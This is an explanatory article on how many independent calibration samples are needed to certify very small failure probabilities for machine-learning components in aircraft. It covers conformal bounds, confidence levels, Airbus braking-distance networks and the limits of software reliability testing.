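# How many calibration samples it takes to certify very small failure probabilities

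## Failure rates, calibration, and where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

Anyone who wants to certify a machine that can kill people has to show that it will seldom do so. For the worst failures of a large aircraft, civil aviation sets the limit at about one in a billion flight hours. Machine learning developers can bound a model's errors through calibration. They run the trained model on labelled cases kept out of training (the calibration set), record how wrong it was on each, and use those errors to set a limit that future errors should rarely exceed. The main attraction of calibration is that it works whatever the distribution of the errors. But supporting a failure rate of δ this way takes about 1/δ independent cases, so a rate of one in a billion would take about a billion cases, which nobody has.

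One example of this gap is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach, which Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) describe in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. They set aside 3,488 real images from nine flights for the final test. Their notional hazard analysis allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per approach for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, such as supplying the aircraft's pitch angle. The runway detector has a much looser target of 10⁻⁴ per approach, because other navigation sources and several layers of consistency checks stand between its output and the controls.

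Suppose a network like this one lacked that protection and its failure would be catastrophic. Even if each test image counted as an hour of flight, 3,488 images would fall short of a billion hours by a factor of nearly 300,000. An image doesn't count as an hour, and the images aren't even 3,488 separate pieces of evidence, because those from the same approach look much alike. If we count approaches instead, nine flights are too few even for the easier target.

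### A rate, a bound and the confidence in it

A failure probability must be stated per unit of use or time. For a runway detector, the natural unit is one image or one approach. Aviation rules use an average per flight hour, which is the expected number of failures over the whole life of every aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), engineers normally take the probability for a typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight in hours. The risk from a danger that exists only during landing is therefore averaged over the whole flight, including cruise.

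Calibration produces a probability per use. For example, a network might estimate the distance to the runway, and its developers might have 99 held-out images for which the true distance is known. They compute the error on each image and take the 95th smallest, 40 metres in this example, as the limit. The system then reports its estimate plus or minus 40 metres. If the next image comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the limit is 5 in 100. This limit is a conformal bound, and its miss rate, δ, is the probability that a new case falls outside the reported range, here 5 in 100.

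That argument holds for any error distribution, so statisticians call the result distribution-free. It still requires the new image to come from the same source as the calibration images, so ninety-nine images taken in summer give no guarantee for a runway under snow.

Guaranteeing a lower miss rate means choosing a larger error from the ranking as the limit. With the largest of the 99 errors as the limit, the miss rate is 1 in 100, and the 99 cases give no finite limit for any lower rate. Even under the generous assumption that the 3,488 landing images are independent, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee with a finite limit is 1 in 3,489.

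A second limitation is that the 1 in 100 is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn (a marginal guarantee), and they drew only one. If that set happened to contain no difficult images, its largest error is too small and the true miss rate is above 1%. The chance that 99 random images all avoid the worst 1% of cases is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, and in each of those draws the true miss rate exceeds 1%. The chance that they all avoid the worst 3% is 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. So the developers can claim a miss rate of at most 3% with 95% confidence, but a miss rate of at most 1% with only about 63% confidence. The confidence level is how often the calibration procedure would produce a bound that meets the claimed miss rate in use. To improve both the miss rate and the confidence level at once, the developers need more data.

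A miss may matter a great deal or not at all. If an estimate is off by 41 metres when the system's stated bound was 40, the effect depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses that estimate. Aviation accounts for this by grading failures according to their consequences.

### The severity table

The rules for large aircraft grade "failure conditions" by severity. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. Each grade has a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest average probability the regulator allows. The FAA's grades and numbers match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which appear in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* together with the neighbouring rule on system safety, CS 25.1309.

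| Severity | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Allowed likelihood, in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins or capabilities | Some discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins or capabilities | Physical distress, possibly injuries; significantly more work for the crew | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
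| Hazardous | Greatly reduced margins or capabilities | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; a crew too burdened to rely on | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The numerical targets are less strict than they look. Applicants don't have to calculate a probability for minor failure conditions, and for catastrophic ones the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of the objective as "on the order of" it. The FAA also doesn't rely on the calculation alone. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and a calculation that reaches 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

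A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the verbal definition, an extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulate 75 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given catastrophic condition has about a 7% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

### How the number arose

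Before the 1950s, aircraft systems were mostly simple and self-contained, and regulators could write rules for individual parts. In *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, Vincent (2021) traces the shift towards using probability to the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s, whose many connections made them hard to judge part by part, and then to Concorde.

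The arithmetic itself is short, and the FAA sets it out in a historical appendix. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated, roughly, that the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. For Concorde it concluded that severe accidents due to systems should be rarer than one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all catastrophic conditions together. That total was awkward to use, since checking it meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results. So the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

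10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ for all systems together, and 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each condition.

The share went into the British airworthiness requirements, and the FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The European text has the same steps, but EASA is more open about the last one, writing that the hundred conditions were assumed "arbitrarily". An older European version, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, starts from the same accident rate and 10%. Vincent gives a different starting point, roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, and treats 10⁻⁷ as a deliberate improvement on the record. The official texts are the better authority on their own derivation, but both accounts arrive at the same objective.

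One in a billion is a historical accident rate divided by two round numbers. If the British had assumed a thousand conditions instead of a hundred, the figure would be 10⁻¹⁰. The figure is also not a forecast of accidents. If all hundred conditions occurred at exactly the maximum allowed rate, the fleet of a thousand aircraft described above would average seven or eight catastrophic failures over its lifetime, which no regulator would call success. The FAA states that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that it has left them unchanged because the safety achieved in service, using fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as the numerical limits, has been acceptable. One could reasonably argue for a target ten times higher or lower, but the change would make very little difference for a learned component with a few thousand test images.

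### Numbers for hardware, grades for software

Aircraft makers never measured 10⁻⁹ directly, even for hardware. They calculate it, usually with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and works down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. For example, if a catastrophe requires two sensors to fail, each sensor fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in a one-hour flight, and the failures are independent, then the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers can measure each sensor's own rate by testing, since a hundred units running side by side collect 100,000 hours in about six weeks.

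Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one lightning strike or maintenance mistake disables both sensors, which is called a common-cause failure, the probability of losing both is that of the strike or the mistake, not the square of one sensor's failure probability. The FAA therefore expects specific studies of whether supposedly independent parts are independent. It treats any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic.

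Software fits badly into this scheme because it doesn't wear out and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Hazard analysts still have to consider what happens when software misbehaves, and *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that a function that does the wrong thing is often more dangerous than one that stops. But analysts do not give the software a failure rate. Testing every state of a complex system is impossible or impractical, and work published in 1993 showed how far ordinary testing falls short of verifying the rates in question.

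Regulators settled on development assurance levels as a substitute. Software receives a grade based on the severity of what could go wrong: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. The grade determines how rigorously the developers must work. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* summarises DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, as objectives for the development process, activities that satisfy those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been satisfied. Developers write and check Level A software with the greatest care, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours, and a Level A grade does not mean that it does. EASA explains in its guidance on machine learning that a digital component usually contributes only the reliability of its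 inputs and of the hardware that runs it to the probability calculation.

### Why a learned component falls between the two

Once trained, a network is as deterministic as any other software, so the same image always produces the same answer. One might conclude that it should get a grade rather than a failure probability.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why the conclusion doesn't follow. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, starts from the inputs. The network is always right on some and always wrong on others, but which of them turn up in operation is a matter of chance. Let e(x) be 1 if the network answers wrongly on input x and 0 if it answers correctly, and let Pr(x) be the probability that x occurs in use. Then

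Pr(failure) = Σ e(x) · Pr(x), summed over all possible inputs x.

If a million images were equally likely and the network got 200 of them wrong, its failure probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per image, even though the network itself is deterministic. This probability depends on both the network and the conditions it operates in. If the aircraft flew to foggier airports, the distribution of images, Pr(x), would change, and so would the failure rate, even with the same network weights. An estimate of the failure probability is therefore only as reliable as the description of the system's intended operating conditions, called its operational design domain.

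The same formula would apply to a conventional program with a bug. The difference is whether developers expect errors to remain when they finish. In conventional software, an error is a departure from a requirement, and an engineer who finds it can trace it to particular lines and fix them. In a network, as Durand and colleagues note, millions of parameters come from data, and nobody can trace one of them to a requirement. Network developers expect some wrong answers to remain and routinely measure how many. Once a component has a known error rate of, say, one in a thousand images, a safety analyst can hardly leave it out of the fault tree just because the team followed a careful process.

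Pai therefore expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a quantitative safety objective for learned components. EASA is already moving in this direction. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, it wants the model's performance metrics to yield a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure. The analysis then includes the learned component alongside the hardware, with a failure rate that has to come from data.

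### From hours to inputs

The objective is per flight hour and the error rate is per input, so the analyst has to convert. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 in an hour. If any single miss causes the failure, the probability of failure in an hour is at most 36,000 × δ, however the misses cluster. Keeping that below 10⁻⁹ requires

δ ≤ 10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

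Even the objective for minor failures, 10⁻³ per hour, becomes 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per image. The landing images could support a miss rate of 1 in 3,489 at best, which would permit about ten misses an hour.

Running a camera at ten images a second does not make the evidence quick to collect. Recording the required number of independent images, about 3.6 × 10¹³, would take a billion hours at that speed, and even longer in practice because consecutive images are nowhere near independent.

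Two features of the system can loosen the per-image limit. The first is how long the network runs. If it runs only for a three-minute approach in a two-hour flight, the allowed failure probability for the flight is 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the network processes 1,800 images. The limit is then about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per image, forty times the earlier figure. Averaged over a flight of the same length, the Xwing detector's 10⁻⁴ per approach becomes 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, five times the 10⁻⁵ in the table for major failures.

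The other is redundancy over time. Suppose the system fails only after ten misses in a row. If misses were independent, a miss rate of about 4% per image would be enough to meet 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a few hundred test images could provide much of the evidence for that rate. But ten images cover only one second of flight, so low sun that blinds the camera in the first image will very probably still be there in the tenth.

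## How many samples a calibrated aircraft network needs

A larger calibration set should support a lower miss rate. Airbus has calibrated a network that estimates how much runway an aircraft needs to brake to a stop, using far more cases than the runway detector's developers had. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports a calibration set of 181,000 cases. We can find the lowest miss rate that this many cases can support with a ranking argument and a little algebra, and the same argument applies to any calibrated system.

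### A network that must not under-estimate

Engineers already have physics models of braking that the authorities have validated, but these models usually need too much memory and computing time to run on board. Airbus therefore trained a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate one. The team ran the physics model to produce 544,000 cases for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for a final test.

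An over-estimate of the distance may cause a needless warning, while an under-estimate may let a crew land on a runway that is too short. Ducoffe therefore counts the network as safe on an input if its distance is at least as long as the physics model's, and counts an under-estimate as a miss. After ordinary training, the network under-estimated the distance on 55% of the test cases, about what one would expect from a model trained to be right on average.

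The crude remedy is to find the worst under-estimate in the calibration set and add that amount to every later prediction. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) introduced this method, along with a way to train the network so that the correction stays small. The shifted network was still less accurate, with a mean squared error of 94, against about 5 for an ordinary network without the shift. But its miss rate on the test set was at most 10⁻⁵, or no more than one miss in 181,000 cases.

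Ducoffe also guarantees a miss rate of at most 4 × 10⁻⁴, at a "risk level" of 10⁻⁹. This risk level is β, the probability of drawing a calibration set so unrepresentative that the true miss rate exceeds 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the confidence level is 1−β. The aviation target is also 10⁻⁹, but it applies to the miss rate itself, and the guaranteed limit is 400,000 times larger.

### The rank rule

Call the size of the error on a case its score. By the ranking argument from the 40-metre example, a new score from the same source is no larger than the k-th smallest of n calibration scores with probability k/(n+1), or a little more if some scores tie. A promised miss rate of δ requires k/(n+1) ≥ 1−δ, and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is

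k = ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The rule fails when k comes out as n+1, because the developers have no such score. Requiring k ≤ n gives (n+1)(1−δ) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

With 98 cases and δ = 0.01, for example, k = ⌈98.01⌉ = 99, one more than the number of cases. The only bound the developers can then promise is infinite, which is valid but useless. If the errors have a known physical maximum, they can quote that instead, but they could do so without any data.

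### What confidence costs

The guarantee so far holds only on average over calibration sets, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) objects to it for that reason. Developers who want a guarantee about the specific bound they obtained need the confidence calculation, which works for any number of calibration images n, not only 99.

Suppose they use the largest of the n scores as the bound. Let t be the level that a new score exceeds with probability exactly δ. The bound is too low only if all n calibration scores landed below t. Each score does so with probability 1−δ, and the scores are independent, so

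P(true miss rate exceeds δ) = (1−δ)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/β) ÷ −ln(1−δ) ≈ ln(1/β)/δ.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so n is about 3/δ. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which says that after n independent trials without a failure, the failure probability is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Nuclear engineers use the same result when they run a safety code 59 times on randomly drawn inputs. The highest result then bounds 95% of all possible results with 95% confidence. They need 59 runs because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, which is below 0.05, while 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051. The method goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in the 1940s, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) treats calibration on held-out cases as a conditional version of it.

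The two guarantees differ most visibly at n = 1/δ − 1, the smallest calibration set that gives a finite bound. There (1−δ)ⁿ is about 1/e for any small δ, so every team that collects just enough data has about a 37% chance of a miss rate above δ, the same as the developers with 99 images. The average over calibration sets still stays within δ because the other sets give miss rates below δ, some far below.

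Seeing a failure raises the price. Perhaps the largest score would make the bound too wide to be useful, and the developers plan to use the second largest. That bound is too low if at most one score lands above t, which has probability

(1−δ)ⁿ + nδ(1−δ)ⁿ⁻¹.

This falls to 5% when nδ is about 4.7. The same sum applies to a test that tolerates one failure, which raises Wilks's 59 runs to 93. Tolerating two failures takes about 6.3/δ samples.

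The number of runs and the number of failures allowed must be fixed before the data are seen. Suppose a tester plans to accept a system after 59 runs with no failures but, if one occurs, extends the test to 93 runs and accepts if there are no more. If the system's true failure rate is 5%, the chance of accepting it is about 7.5%, although either plan alone would have kept that chance below 5%. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) found a version of this mistake in published work on control systems that let the levels depend on the calibration data.

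Coppola and Mazo object more broadly to using conformal guarantees for pass-or-fail outcomes. If an unsafe run scores 1 and a safe run scores 0, the calibrated bound can only be 0, which predicts a safe run, or 1, which holds for any run, safe or unsafe. Because a bound of 1 still satisfies the guarantee, a high confidence level need not mean that unsafe runs are rare. They recommend ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion, such as the one Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. When no failure occurs, the one-sided version of that interval gives the same limit of about ln(1/β)/n, so the sample sizes below apply with either method.

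| Miss rate δ | Cases for a finite bound, average guarantee | Cases at 95% confidence, no score above the bound | Cases at 95% confidence, one score above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 | 299,572 | about 474,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 10 million | about 30 million | about 47 million |
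| 10⁻⁸ | about 100 million | about 300 million | about 470 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

These are minimums. For everyday use, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) gives a typical calibration size of 10/δ to 100/δ, which is 10 to 100 billion cases when δ is one in a billion. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 cases suffice for most purposes. That is reasonable for a miss rate of 10%, but 1,000 cases give no finite bound for miss rates below about one in a thousand.

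Raising the confidence level takes much less extra data than lowering the miss rate, because the required n grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) makes the same point about a related method. Going from 95% confidence to Ducoffe's 99.9999999% multiplies the required data by about seven, since ln(1/β) rises from 3.0 to 20.7. Cutting the miss rate by the same factor, from 5% to one in a billion, would multiply it by 50 million.

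### What 181,000 cases can support

For the Airbus network, the average guarantee allows a miss rate of 1/181,001, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. At 95% confidence, the allowed rate is 3.0/181,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. At Ducoffe's much stricter confidence level, it is 20.7/181,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

That last figure is about 3.5 times lower than the 4 × 10⁻⁴ that Ducoffe reports from the same data. The difference comes from the mathematics, not the network. The team used Bernstein's inequality, which bounds an unknown failure probability by the observed proportion of failures plus a remainder. Because the team chose the shift by looking at the calibration set, the inequality had to hold for every possible shift at once, which loosened the bound further. The ranking argument needs no such allowance because it already applies to the largest score in the set.

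Hoeffding's inequality, a common textbook tool, would have given a much looser bound here, because its remainder shrinks only with the square root of n and would be about 7.6 × 10⁻³. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same inequality when it states that a confidence-type guarantee takes on the order of 1/δ² samples where a conformal one takes 1/δ. At a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 600 samples. Wilks's 59 runs give the same guarantee if none of them fails, so a confidence-type guarantee needs only about three times as many samples as a conformal one.

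To certify a failure probability of one in a billion, the team would need about 5,500 times as many calibration cases for the average guarantee and about 16,500 times as many for 95% confidence. Unusually, it might be able to get them, because each case is a run of the physics model rather than an actual landing. If a run took one second, a thousand processors would finish a billion runs in about 12 days.

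But the result would show only that the network's output seldom falls below the physics model's, and any error in the physics model would remain. It would also depend on how the team drew the inputs. Ducoffe points out that the distribution can be a convenient one, such as uniform over a chosen domain, and that the meaning of the miss rate then depends on the domain. Suppose the inputs are uniform and real landings cluster in a thousandth of the domain. If the network's misses all lie in that thousandth, a miss rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ over the domain becomes 5.5 × 10⁻³ per landing. Certification authorities want the domain to extend beyond real operations, which is prudent but makes a uniform average less informative about those operations.

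Airbus researchers have also tried to avoid sampling probabilities. Gauffriau, Ducoffe and Malgouyres (2021) assume that the physics model is monotonic, which for braking means that a higher speed never shortens the distance. When the network is monotonic too, one can divide the inputs into cells and compare only their corners. If the network's answer at the easiest corner of a cell is at least the physics model's answer at the hardest corner, no input in that cell can produce an under-estimate. The guarantee then covers the whole domain and allows no misses, but it depends on the physics model being monotonic. Accuracy again falls. In Ducoffe's comparison, the typical error rises from 3.3 for an unconstrained network to 445.7. Work on the same use case continues with static analysis, which derives limits on a program's output from its code. The tutorial talk *(Hyper)Safety Certification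 of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses the case as a running example.

### Why no cleverer rule escapes

The rank rule discards a lot of information because it ignores the actual sizes of the errors. A rule that used them might need fewer cases. If a thousand errors are all below one metre, for example, few engineers would expect the next to be a kilometre. But that expectation assumes something about the shape of the distribution, and a distribution-free guarantee cannot depend on such an assumption.

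To see this, take any rule whatever that turns n scores into a bound. Suppose that when all n scores are 0, it returns some finite bound B. Now imagine a source that produces a score of 0 with probability 1−ε and a score of B+1 with probability ε. With probability (1−ε)ⁿ the developers see nothing but zeros and the rule returns B. The next score then exceeds B with probability ε. The miss rate of the rule on this source is therefore at least

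ε(1−ε)ⁿ.

Choosing ε = 1/(n+1) makes this at least 1/(e(n+1)), or roughly 1/(en). Any rule that guarantees δ for every source therefore needs at least about 0.37/δ cases, or about 368 million when δ is one in a billion.

This leaves open a possible saving of a factor of e over the rank rule, but a harder source of scores rules it out for any rule that always returns a finite bound. For any such rule, we can build a list of scores in which each entry is larger than every bound the rule could return from data made up of earlier entries. If we draw scores uniformly from a long enough list, the new score is the largest of the n+1 with probability as close to 1/(n+1) as we like, and whenever it is the largest, it exceeds the bound. So no such rule can improve on the rank rule.

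The first source is enough for the confidence version. Let ε be slightly more than δ. The developers see only zeros with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, and whenever they do, their bound has a true miss rate above δ. To keep that probability below β, they need the same ln(1/β)/δ cases as before, with no factor saved.

These proofs don't use the network's accuracy, so a more accurate network needs just as many cases to support the same δ. Its smaller errors do give a tighter bound, which can determine whether the system is usable. The number of cases can be reduced only by making an assumption about the errors, such as monotonicity or a formula for how quickly large errors become rare.

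### Runway boxes and a flight-test alarm

Two recent aviation studies used much smaller datasets. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) calibrated two off-the-shelf object detectors that draw a box around the runway in a camera image. A later stage of the landing system looks for the runway's corners inside the box, so a box that cuts off a corner can spoil the position estimate. The original detectors' boxes overlapped the runway well but very rarely enclosed all of it. Calibration moved each side of the box outwards by about 7 to 12 pixels on average.

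The promised miss rate was 0.3, meaning that up to 30% of boxes could fail to contain the runway. In the test, the calibrated boxes contained it in 74% to 77% of cases. The data could have supported a much lower rate, though less low than the number of images suggests. A box has four sides, and Zouzou and colleagues calibrate each separately at a quarter of the total miss rate. The rank rule then needs δ/4 ≥ 1/(n+1), or

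δ ≥ 4/(n+1).

If all 2,315 test images had gone into calibration, the lowest rate would be 4/2,316, about 1 in 580. With a fifth of them, the share the paper mentions for its conformal experiments, it would be about 1 in 116. Using the worst of the four side errors as a single score would remove the factor of four. But the guarantee covers only boxes that the detector has drawn. When the detector finds no runway, there is no box to enlarge, and a safety analyst would have to count that failure separately.

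In the second study, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) tested a warning system for test pilots. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre on an aircraft whose exact characteristics are uncertain. A run became unsafe when the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the alarm had to sound a quarter of a second before that. They collected 50 unsafe runs for each version of the monitor and tried a range of target miss rates, where a miss is an unsafe run without a timely alarm. The monitor's miss rate, averaged over ten such sets, stayed within its targets.

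With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the rank rule can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. For any lower target, the bound is infinite and the alarm always sounds. Luo and colleagues had already proved a more general result. If an alarm depends only on how a new case ranks among n unsafe examples, and its target miss rate is δ, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (n+1)δ. If Feldman and colleagues had set a target of one miss in a thousand, any such alarm would have sounded in at least 94.9% of safe runs.

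At 95% confidence, 50 runs would support a miss rate of about 5.8%, but only if the developers had not used them to build the model. Feldman and colleagues use the same 50 runs to build the classifier and to calibrate it. The average guarantee still holds, but the confidence calculation doesn't automatically apply. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that earlier finite-sample results of this type covered only methods with a separate calibration set.

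The 2% applies only to runs that become unsafe, so the rate of missed dangers across all manoeuvres is lower, but certifying a very small rate still takes a very large number of manoeuvres. If one manoeuvre in a thousand becomes unsafe and the alarm misses one unsafe run in a million, one manoeuvre in a billion would become unsafe without warning. Calibrating that alarm takes about a million unsafe examples, which would take a billion manoeuvres to collect. Unsafe examples are easier to collect in simulation, but the guarantee then holds only if the real aircraft is a random draw from the simulated ones.

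### Why a video is not a thousand samples

Every formula above counts independent cases, and camera frames from one landing are not independent. Suppose one landing in a hundred has low sun, and a network fails on every frame of those landings and on no others. The developers film 100 landings of 1,800 frames each, which gives them 180,000 frames, about as many cases as Airbus. The chance that none of the 100 landings has low sun is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, the developers see no failures, and the rule of three, applied to frames, gives a miss rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, although the true rate is 1%. Applied to the 100 landings, the rule gives an upper bound of 3%, which is correct.

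The effective sample size of real footage lies between the two counts, because a few frames in a landing may fail independently of the others. But without a model of how failures cluster, the only safe count is the number of landings.

One remedy is to keep a single frame from each recording. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) do this for a controller that hands over to a safer one when danger is near. They pick one state at random from each simulated run. They acknowledge that the guarantee may still fail, because calibration changes when the controller hands over and therefore which states it reaches.

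Their second step avoids that problem by running the final controller and giving each complete run one score, its smallest safety margin. Landings can be scored the same way, using the worst error in each approach. The guarantee then applies to each approach, which is closer to what a safety analyst needs, and n is the number of approaches. The nine flights behind the runway detector's 3,488 test images would then support a miss rate of 1 in 10.

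Independence matters less among the new cases than among the calibration samples. In an example from Luo and colleagues, if each calibration clip comes from a different drive, the promised miss rate holds for any single new driving clip, even when many new clips come from one drive. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the misses cluster. Luo and colleagues think a single driver has little reason to care about this, since most drivers will face at most one such danger, but a company with a large fleet might. Clustering also matters for an aircraft that relies on several frames in succession, because the danger there is a run of misses within one approach.

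### What small-sample corrections can change

Many engineering teams have a hundred calibration cases and cannot expect to get a million, and recent work has tried to make such small sets more useful. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) start from the exact distribution of the true coverage (one minus the miss rate). When the bound is the k-th smallest of n scores and no scores tie, this is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k, a result that the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also derives. For n = 100 and a promised coverage of 90%, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that about 46% of calibrated systems have a true coverage below 90% and about 10% have one below 86%.

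The correction is to take a higher-ranked score, the 96th smallest of the 100 instead of the usual 91st. This lowers the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% to about 2%. It also widens the bound, but the correction is useful because a certifier has to judge one particular system.

Like the other methods, the correction can't go beyond the largest score. With 100 cases and 95% confidence, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is about 3%. The ordinary average guarantee reaches 1 in 101 on the same data, so adopting the correction means claiming less. That is an argument in its favour, but it leaves small datasets further from 10⁻⁹.

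Adding synthetic cases doesn't remove the limit either. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) combines a small real calibration set, of 15 cases in one example, with 1,000 synthetic ones. If the synthetic cases resemble the real ones, the resulting bounds can be much more useful than 15 real cases alone would allow, but the guaranteed coverage still depends on the number of real cases. The proof with the two-valued source shows why this is unavoidable. However much synthetic data the rule uses, a rare large error in the real source will be absent from 15 real cases nearly every time.

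Finer guarantees require more samples. A network can do well on average over all landings but badly on wet runways, and Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend their method particularly for systems with a separate bound for each region of the inputs. Each region then needs its own calibration set. If Airbus divided its 181,000 cases equally among 100 combinations of runway and weather, each would have 1,810, and the lowest miss rate it could guarantee would rise from 1 in 181,001 for all landings to 1 in 1,811 for each combination.

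## Flight-control software and the limits of testing

Engineers faced the billion-sample problem before anyone proposed putting a neural network on an aircraft. As airliners came to rely on computerized controls, some researchers hoped to estimate a failure rate for software that could go into a fault tree beside the hardware's. Two papers from 1993 concluded that nobody could establish a rate as low as aviation requires before the software entered service. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing would be needed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence a long run without failures can justify.

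### How long the test would take

Butler and Finelli start where Pai later started for networks: the program is deterministic, but its inputs arrive by chance. If it fails on a fraction p of its inputs and receives K of them an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1−p)ᴷᵗ ≈ p × K × t, when the result is small.

In one example, the allowed failure probability is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing several copies in parallel shortens the expected time to the first failure in proportion to the number of copies.

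| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies. The times are also average waits for a single failure, and a zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long. However, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours is ten times stricter than the severity table's objective of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take an average of 11 years to produce a failure.

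For a flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second, the permitted failure probability is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. That is a tenth of the limit for a camera running at the same rate, because the total permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ applies to ten hours instead of one.

### Removing bugs and extending the trend

Developers also test programs during development, fixing the bugs they find and testing again, so the failure rate falls. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling rate and uses it to predict the failure rate of the latest version without lengthy testing of that version.

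Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure rates from an earlier experiment. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage of repair and on 0.077% at the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of the six failure rates implies that each repair cuts the rate about fourfold. If the trend continued, the rate would fall below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ once the developers had removed 23 bugs.

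But testers have to find bug 23 before they can remove it. On the fitted line, it causes one failure in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take 340,000 years to appear. A finished program that just met the requirement would take 1.14 million years to fail, so the growth model shortens the wait by a factor of a little over three. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

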